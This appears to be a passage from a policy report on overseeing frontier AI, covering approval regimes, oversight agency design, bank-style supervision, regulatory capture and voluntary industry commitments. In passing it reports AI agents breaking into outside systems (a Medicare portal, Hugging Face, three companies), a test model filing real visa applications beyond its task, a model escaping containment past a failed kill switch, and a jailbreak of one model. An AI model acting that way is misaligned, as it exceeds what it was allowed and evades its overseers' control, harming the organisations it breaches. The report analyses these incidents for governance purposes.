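China already has something close to advance approval for public chatbots. Its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services.

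The company has to prove that its service is acceptable. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The interim rules create no special appeal and set no deadline for the regulator's decision, so the company has to keep waiting if officials do nothing.

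The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. That is almost one every working day, so a government can run a large approval system without stopping the industry. The figures are weaker evidence that approval can control the dangers of frontier models, because the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, which officials can check with a list of questions. Officials can't use such a list to find out whether a model will break into a hospital's network. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

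In both China and the United States, companies in practice wait for government consent that the main text of the rules does not clearly require. Chinese companies at least have a published standard to prepare for.

### Weighing prevented harm against delay

If people gain $20 million a day from having a new model instead of its predecessor, a 19-day suspension costs them $380 million. To be worthwhile, a suspension meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster would have to lower the chance of that disaster by more than 0.38 percentage points. The threshold rises to 0.6 points for a 30-day delay and 1.8 points for a 90-day delay. These are large reductions for a single model, but they are conceivable if the model can attack infrastructure in a way no earlier model could.

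A delay lowers the chance of harm only if somebody uses the time to make the model safer or protect its potential victims. In June, Anthropic used the time to build a better filter. But if older models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, the filter prevented very little, and the suspension almost certainly did more harm than it prevented. Before restricting a model, officials should therefore compare what it can do with what attackers can already do using other available tools.

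Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for such comparisons. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A government could adopt a similar scale, but it would need to set the threshold for action itself, because companies that sell the models have an interest in a high one.

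Delay can also cause harm directly, because defenders lose the model too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the June restrictions. Early access for the order's trusted partners could reduce this harm, but if officials chose only large American companies, small hospitals and foreign allies would still have to wait. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

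That choice also creates an opportunity for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or who holds back a model while a company his family has invested in releases its own. There is no evidence that either has happened. The suspicion about June has a more concrete basis, because the administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

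OpenAI's treatment weakens that suspicion but doesn't remove it. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, which suggests that officials cared about hacking ability. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and let it keep serving selected partners, while it gave Anthropic an immediate order backed by criminal penalties. The government may have had a sound reason for the difference, such as Amazon's report, but outsiders can't tell without published criteria. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to hold models of equal ability to the same standard and let developers challenge unequal treatment in court.

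None of these powers would have helped against Kimi K2.7, which was still available to hackers while Fable 5 was offline. American export rules also generally exempt technology that anyone can obtain freely, so publishing a model's weights may take it outside the law that Lutnick used. A government worried about a downloadable model has to act before publication, when the evidence is weakest and a mistake may deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. If a model stays on its developer's computers, officials can wait for better evidence because they can still have it switched off.

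## How to build a government oversight body

In June 2026 the American government took two AI models offline in a day, but it had no office with published standards, enough experts and a settled procedure for deciding when to do so. Anyone designing such an office has to decide what legal powers it has, where it sits in government, how independent it is, how it is staffed and funded, how much it can keep secret, and how courts and legislatures review its work.

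### Seven design choices

An office with no legal powers, such as CAISI, depends on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. If officials have broad powers with few conditions, however, they can stop a product on suspicion and never explain why. A reasonable minimum is the power to demand documents, examine unreleased models and order a company to fix a specific defect. The power to halt a release needs stricter conditions and a quick way to bring the case before a judge.

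Where an oversight office sits in government affects which warnings its superiors want to hear. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then abolished it and moved regulation to a new agency, because critics doubted that one body could do both jobs honestly. But an office with few ties to the rest of government may not receive classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and it may have no senior politician to defend it when money is short.

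If a president or minister can direct every decision a regulator makes, a company's political connections may count for more than the safety of its model. But if nobody can direct or remove the regulator, a bad one can stay in office for years. A common compromise lets politicians set policy and appoint the regulator's leaders but keeps them out of individual cases.

Pay is an obstacle to hiring everywhere. The main American civil service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. An office that pays ordinary government salaries may have staff who can't tell whether a developer's technical explanation is true, while one that hires only from the leading companies may adopt their assumptions. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. The June executive order took a smaller step by directing the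 government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists.

An office that depends on a yearly vote can lose its funding without any change to the law that created it. Fees from developers avoid that, but there are so few frontier developers that the office would depend heavily on each one. Suppose it assigns 20 examiners to each of six developers and employs another 60 people to test models. At $400,000 a person, including overheads, the 180 staff cost $72 million a year, or $12 million per developer. If one developer stopped paying, the office would lose a sixth of its income. A flat fee would also take 2.4% of revenue from a company at the states' $500 million threshold and a trivial share from the largest. Fees should therefore rise with company size, and the legislature should cover any shortfall.

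The halt to CAISI's reports showed the harm done by too much secrecy, but publishing everything would help attackers. An oversight body could publish each finding after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed, unless a senior official gives written reasons for withholding it.

Companies need court review to defend themselves against arbitrary orders, but too much review can stop an agency from acting at all. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. American judges have since come to defer less to agencies. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, so Congress would have to spell out an AI regulator's powers.

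Legislatures can also force a review of an agency by making its powers expire. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress's auditors would examine each part before then. A much shorter period would make it harder to recruit good people, and developers might simply wait for the law to lapse.

### Five offices compared

The budgets below cover different activities and years, so they show only the rough scale of each office.

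| Office | Powers | Staff | Budget | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests by agreement; cannot compel anyone | "Tiny", according to ABC News | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Commerce Department, through NIST; informally, the White House |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests by agreement; cannot compel anyone | More than 100 technical specialists | About £66 million a year | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
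| AI Office (EU) | Can demand information and access; the Commission can order fixes or a recall, and impose fines | More than 125 | €46.5 million when it was set up | European Commission |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Receives reports; the attorney general seeks fines | SB 53 creates no separate AI unit | Part of the state's emergency budget | Governor |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services (New York) | Receives reports and company registrations; can write rules | Duties on developers start in January 2027 | Fees from large developers | Superintendent of Financial Services, whom the governor appoints |

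CAISI has the weakest foundation of the five. No statute establishes it, so a Commerce secretary could close it. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. CAISI's $10 million is roughly one eight-thousandth of that, so it is easy to overlook, but increasing it would also cost little.

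CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Britain's institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but it has several times the funding, which helps explain why it has published more detailed research on frontier models.

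The EU AI Office is the only one of the five with strong powers over the models themselves. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a company for documents and, if these don't settle the matter, examine the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It may then open a formal dialogue in which the company offers commitments. Finally, the Commission can require the company to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise.

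The Hugging Face attack gave the office its first important case. OpenAI reported the attack, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). It is still unclear whether the law required any report. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. The office can order one at its discretion.

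The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. Recalling an American model would therefore be a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one, which is a good reason for the office to publish its evidence.

California's emergency office has experience coordinating responses to fires and earthquakes, but judging a developer's account of a misbehaving model is new to it. New York's financial regulator already supervises banks and insurers, and has for years required them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. So it is probably better prepared to question a company's explanation, though it will still need AI specialists.

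### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

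The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

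An accident during testing at Anthropic had already prompted what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as the Force's first "action". Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. The Force told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

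Little law backs the warning. Fischer and Presta find no federal statute that clearly requires a company to report an AI breakout. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic, by contrast, had itself reported the visa applications to the government. Companies will learn not to report incidents if reporting brings a public rebuke and staying quiet risks no penalty.

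Michael is responsible for a better system, meant to warn officials early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that he described progress towards national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, but it mentions no text, deadline or penalty.

The Force has done more for the victims of attacks. It recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cyber incidents and weaknesses in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). If agencies accept the recommendation, a hospital that reported an AI-driven break-in would have less reason to fear a penalty for poor security. However, the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats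 was due to expire in December.

On 3 December the Force agreed a timetable with the six companies that had signed the White House accord, so outsiders can at least see when a company has broken a promise. According to Stan, besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, in the White House wording printed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

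The Justice Department may have given those promises some weight after the fact. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on the same day the department issued guidance that refers to the accord and tells companies to expect prosecutors to ask about their controls. The department also insisted that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

The Force is essentially a committee that coordinates powerful people. Its members can act through their own departments. For example, the FTC can sue a company for deceiving customers, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. But the Force has no power to make rules, and some of its leaders have competing interests. In May, Michael's department announced agreements to use eight leading AI companies' systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*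 (2026). Michael, who is designing the reporting system, therefore works for one of the industry's important customers. Nothing the Force has produced so far replaces a permanent office with legal powers, but the report due in February could recommend one.

### How supervisors work inside large banks

Banks have been under a much closer form of oversight, called standing supervision, for decades. A government team follows one company all year instead of waiting for a complaint or a product launch. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns such teams to the largest banks. Examiners read internal risk reports, board papers and audits, check the bank's financial models and question its managers. They see far more than investors do and must keep nearly all of it confidential.

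The Fed enforces its examiners' findings in stages. The examiners first write to the bank about a "matter requiring attention", or one requiring "immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank replies with a plan and dates, and the examiners check the fix before closing the matter. If the bank delays, the Fed can lower the bank's rating, which may restrict mergers and expansion. It can then negotiate a private agreement and, after that, issue public orders, impose fines and remove managers.

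Silicon Valley Bank went through the early stages of this process and failed anyway. It lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits, and its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about its ability to cope with sudden withdrawals, and in May 2022 they issued three more about its management. They did not issue a finding about interest-rate risk until November 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

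Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review published seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had underestimated some of the dangers and failed to make the bank fix others they knew about. Theyworked on a private agreement with the bank for more than seven months but never finished it. Barr partly blamed a policy change after 2018, which had led staff to collect more evidence before they acted.

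Barr was reviewing his own institution and had argued for stricter rules, so his explanation deserves some caution. The sequence of dates is harder to dispute, and Congress's auditors also criticised the slow escalation. The Fed had the information and legal power to act, but it had no deadline after which an unfixed problem automatically led to a stronger measure.

### Applying supervision to AI developers

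In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for applying supervision to AI. Supervisors have wide access to private information and some discretion over what to require, which suits an industry whose methods change faster than anyone can write detailed rules. This discretion is also the main danger, because outsiders see little of how supervisors use it.

ARI proposes a fuller design, in which a dedicated oversight team, modelled on the Fed's, would examine each developer's safety practices while separate government teams tested its models. ARI wants both because each can reveal problems the other misses. For example, tests may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination may show that the developer never ran a test it had promised. Whistleblowers and incident reports could trigger extra examinations.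 Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any major change within four business days.

A team like this would have been useful before the Medicare portal breach. Twenty examiners could not read billions of agent runs, but they could ask which runs had internet access, which safeguards were off and how often anyone searched the records. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. An examiner who noticed the slow searches in May could have required faster ones before the agent reached Australia.

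Suppose examiners learn that a developer's staff are using a model that can hack into hospitals, and that nobody monitors it at night. To avoid the Fed's mistake, the law could set in advance what happens next. The developer might have two days to submit a plan and ten to install monitoring. If it missed the second deadline, its staff would lose access to the model until examiners had checked the fix, unless a court intervened. These deadlines are illustrative, but any sensible ones would be far shorter than those banks get. Sixteen months passed between the first six findings at Silicon Valley Bank and its failure. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete would grow more than tenfold in that time.

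AI examiners would have to rely more on judgement than bank examiners do. A bank's capital can be measured and compared with a legal minimum, but nobody has an equivalent number for the risk of losing control of a model. Two teams might therefore treat similar AI companies differently. ARI would reduce this problem by giving every team the same minimum federal standards. It would also keep adequacy assessments permanently with the government, even if private verifiers later took over some of the other checks.

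### Should the testers also be the regulator?

Britain keeps its AI tester, AISI, separate from its regulators, while the EU combines the two roles. Companies tend to be more candid with testers who can't fine them, as OpenAI was with AISI. Separate testers can also criticise the regulator. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make rules, so it can blame the Federal Aviation Administration for a weak rule without blaming itself.

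The argument for putting testers and regulators in the same body is that warnings get lost between separate offices. In Britain, a tester who finds that a model can hack hospitals has to persuade someone else to act, and that person may not understand the evidence. Regulators without their own testers also have to accept the developer's account or wait for another agency to test the model.

A workable arrangement is to keep the research team separate from the regulator but require it to report any severe and immediate danger, however it learned of it. Companies would know about this duty from the start. The research team would keep its voluntary relationships with them and could not impose fines. The regulator would have a smaller testing team of its own and a legal right to access any model, which it would use when a developer stopped cooperating. This would cost more than a single office,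 and companies would still be somewhat less open than they are with AISI today. But the research team and companies would still handle ordinary flaws cooperatively, and those are most of what testers find.

### Expertise and capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with their staff that they begin to see problems the same way, so capture rarely requires bribery.

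Standing supervision is especially vulnerable to regulatory capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis and found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. Some interviewees said examiners were won over within weeks of joining the team supervising a bank. Formal ties can also look bad even when they do no harm. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised the bank, until the day the bank failed. Such directors have no role in supervision, and there is no evidence that he influenced it.

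The evidence on people who move between government and industry is less alarming than the anecdotes. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks mainly rewarded lenient officials, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. Banks seem to have hired regulators partly because strict and complicated rules made their knowledge valuable. That gives regulators an incentive to make rules complicated, and the study can't rule out favours in individual cases.

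Capture is harder to prevent in frontier AI than in banking because there are so few possible employers. An examiner who offends one of six companies has offended a large share of their potential employers. An office staffed entirely by people who had never worked in the industry would avoid this problem, but it would miss technical evasions that a former insider would recognise at once. Ignorance can also lead to a kind of capture, because officials who don't understand a model have to believe what the company tells them about it.

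The office should therefore hire from industry and restrict what people do afterwards. ARI proposes regularly rotating examination teams and limiting movement between those teams and the companies they examine. New staff should also sell their shares in AI companies, which could be a serious sacrifice for someone who joined a leading developer early. A one- or two-year ban on working for companies they examined would be reasonable if the government paid enough to make up for it, but a lifetime ban would drive away the people the office needs most.

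Clayton may go further and let industry leaders set up their own safety standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Rotation and cooling-off rules would do little in such a body, because the companies would be in charge from the start.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress traditionally protected regulators from the president by creating commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be fired only for neglect, misconduct or similar reasons. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

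An AI commission on the old model would now be unlikely to work well. If it wrote rules and brought cases against companies as the FTC does, a president could probably remove any member who resisted him. The FTC's current chairman is already a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the White House.

Placing AI supervision in the Federal Reserve, or copying its structure, might protect the overseers from removal by the president. In a May 2025 order, the Supreme Court called the Fed "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and suggested that its members might keep their protection. But the Court based its reasoning on the Fed's history, which a new AI agency would not share, and the Fed has no expertise in frontier models.

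A protected budget is not enough either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Fed instead of Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's new acting director declined to request the next payment and told the staff to stop most of their work.

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can punish a president for a bad AI policy but can't vote out a commissioner. An official with the power to halt such an important technology arguably ought to answer to someone the public elected. This is a good argument for letting the president set general policy. It is much weaker for individual cases, where a president might favour a donor or punish a critic without voters ever finding out.

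Congress can still protect decisions in individual cases from political interference, even if the president can fire the regulator. It can write the danger thresholds into law and require the office to treat equally capable models alike. It can require officials to record every contact with the White House about a particular company and to publish the reasons for every order within a set time. Companies could challenge an order in court, and affected hospitals could challenge a failure to act. A determined president could appoint a weak director anyway, but these rules would leave evidence of how decisions were made, which the June suspension and the delay to GPT-5.6 mostly did not.

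*Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so states can still decide under their own constitutions how much to protect their regulators. So far they have provided little protection, since the offices in California and New York both answer to people the governor appoints.

### Who regulates, the states or Washington

The state offices matter more because Congress has passed no comparable law. Trump and his allies have tried several times to remove the state laws before there is a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt later that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

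In December 2025 Trump then signed an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, the Constitution or a valid federal regulation can do that, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

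In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national framework that would displace many state laws. The White House's summary of its subjects includes children, creators, free speech and jobs, but not catastrophic risk. The states' main objection is therefore that they would give up their rules on frontier models and get nothing equivalent in return.

Companies reasonably complain that fifty different state laws could be costly, but for frontier models that cost is still mostly hypothetical. Only three states have passed laws on these models, and the laws use nearly the same definitions. A developer that prepares one good safety framework has done most of the work needed to comply with all three.

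The better argument for federal control is that Washington has classified intelligence, relations with foreign governments and the means to examine weapons risks, all of which the states lack. Some evidence also suggests that local regulators go easier on local companies. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that when state and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same American banks, the federal examiners lowered ratings nearly twice as often. California is home to most of the leading AI developers and collects a great deal of tax from them, so its officials could also face pressure to go easy on them.

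But a federal law that is weaker than the state laws it replaces would waste this advantage. ARI would let a federal duty replace a state duty only if it covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. For example, a company that met a federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would also satisfy California's 15-day rule, but a federal 15-day deadline would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in force. States could still impose stricter duties. Critics will object that courts would have to compare the laws one duty at a time, which would be slow and uncertain at first. A federal regulator could shorten the process by publishing a list of the state duties it considers equivalent, which companies and states could contest.

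Politics may delay any settlement. Democrats plan many AI bills when they take control of Congress, according to a headline in The Express Tribune, but Trump can veto them. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, state offices will probably still be the only US offices to which frontier developers clearly must report critical safety incidents.

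## Leaving oversight to the companies

Congress has passed no law on frontier models and the states mostly ask for reports, so developers still make most of the safety decisions about their own models. They choose which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be to delay a launch, and how closely to watch the agents their staff use. The Trump administration wants to keep this arrangement. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

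### The case for company-led oversight

Developers can see problems that outsiders miss. Services Australia did not notice the break-in at its Medicare portal, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own records. To find it, a regulator would have needed access to the same records and the expertise to understand them.

A developer can also change its practices within days. Anthropic trained a filter against Amazon's jailbreak in under three weeks, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a bill to change a definition in SB 53. A headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. This example is more ambiguous, because the company stopped without being ordered to, but its own emergency control had failed.

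Companies also have reputations to protect. A hospital is unlikely to buy software from a developer whose agents attack hospitals. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned". The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

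### The case against

Reputation gives a company a reason to be careful, but competition can outweigh it. Suppose two rival developers can each run a safety programme that costs $50 million and saves the developer $80 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust. The programme also delays a launch, so a developer that runs it alone loses $100 million of business to the other. Compared with a situation in which neither runs it, each developer's result is:

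| | Rival runs the programme | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs it | Gains $30 million | Loses $70 million |
| Developer skips it | Gains $100 million | No change |

The developer earns $70 million more by skipping the programme whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both ran it than if neither did. A joint promise to run it helps only if breaking the promise costs more than $70 million on average. If outsiders discover half of all broken promises, the penalty has to exceed $140 million, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

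The table leaves out harm to everyone else. The programme might also spare hospitals and patients $500 million in losses that they could never recover in court, but a company that thinks only about money would ignore those losses. If the programme saved each developer only $30 million, neither would want a joint promise, even one that both were certain to keep.

These numbers are invented, but companies do face this commercial pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company may also be the first to see a problem and still not act on it. A New York Times investigation, which Basu also describes, found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

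### The promises of 2023 and 2024

American companies have made three rounds of joint promises. In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have their models tested internally and by outsiders before release, protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models could do, and mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

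At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The number of signatories later rose to 20. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
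|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Danger thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Testing by outside experts | Companies consider outside evaluations | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Original deadline | None | February 2025 | None |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on the eight 2023 commitments. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was slightly above 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

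The companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, since they have their own reasons to guard such valuable property and get no credit for precautions they keep secret. A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe, either. Agents from OpenAI, the most open company in the study, later broke into Medicare's portal and attacked Hugging Face. The study is good evidence that outsiders can't confirm many of the companies' promises, but much weaker evidence about how safe the companies are.

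Compliance with the Seoul promises was also patchy. By March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in February, missed its own May deadline for a final version and finished in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later called this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the early release experimental, which shows how easily a company can dispute what a promise covers.

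The existence of a framework is weak evidence of its quality. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could have scored much higher by adopting measures their competitors already used, but even one that copied every rival's best practice would have reached only 52%. The grades depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria, and some standards from industries such as nuclear power may not suit software.

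### When a developer rewrites its own framework

Several developers have weakened a framework when it became inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

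In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The revised standard no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems handling the model's weights. Anthropic had reason to consider such insiders a small part of the danger, but a standard that a company can change just before a launch does little to restrain the launch.

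Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its 2023 framework, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. The new version dropped that unconditional promise. Instead, the company committed to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports, and to considering delay in narrower circumstances. Its executives argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on.

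That argument is reasonable, and it is supported by Gan's racing model, in which one company's restraint achieves little. But Anthropic's competitors were almost certain to press ahead in 2023 too. A promise that lapses whenever rivals don't follow offers the least protection when it is most needed. The weakened frameworks are therefore better evidence that common rules are needed than that any one company acted in bad faith.

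Companies sometimes have good reason to change a framework. Early frameworks contained guesses about tests that nobody had yet run, and companies should be able to correct those guesses. Under SB 53, the public can see such a change and the company's reason for it, but California can't reject it.

### How the White House Accord came about

The third round of promises came after several AI break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI.

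The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed in person, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul.

Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the pledge at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg started thinking about it at that dinner, the week before the signing. So a company under scrutiny wrote the first draft of its own rules within days. This may explain why the rules fit on a single page, though it doesn't make them useless.

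### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the text almost clause by clause. It describes "four layers of controls and audits", which resemble the way banks divide up the work of managing risk. For a model that can break into hospital networks, they would work as follows:

1. Internal controls. Engineers monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and after deployment. They look for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the model does not enter other people's systems in unintended ways. An alarm might go off when an agent starts probing a hospital's server.
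2. Internal checking. A team inside the company confirms that the alarms work and that somebody fixes what they reveal.
3. Outside audit. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. Board oversight. An independent committee of directors receives reports from the engineers and from both sets of checkers, and sees that the company deals with the problems.

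The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it could catch dangers that a test just before release would miss. The third layer also comes early, because Illinois will not require an annual outside audit until 2028. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

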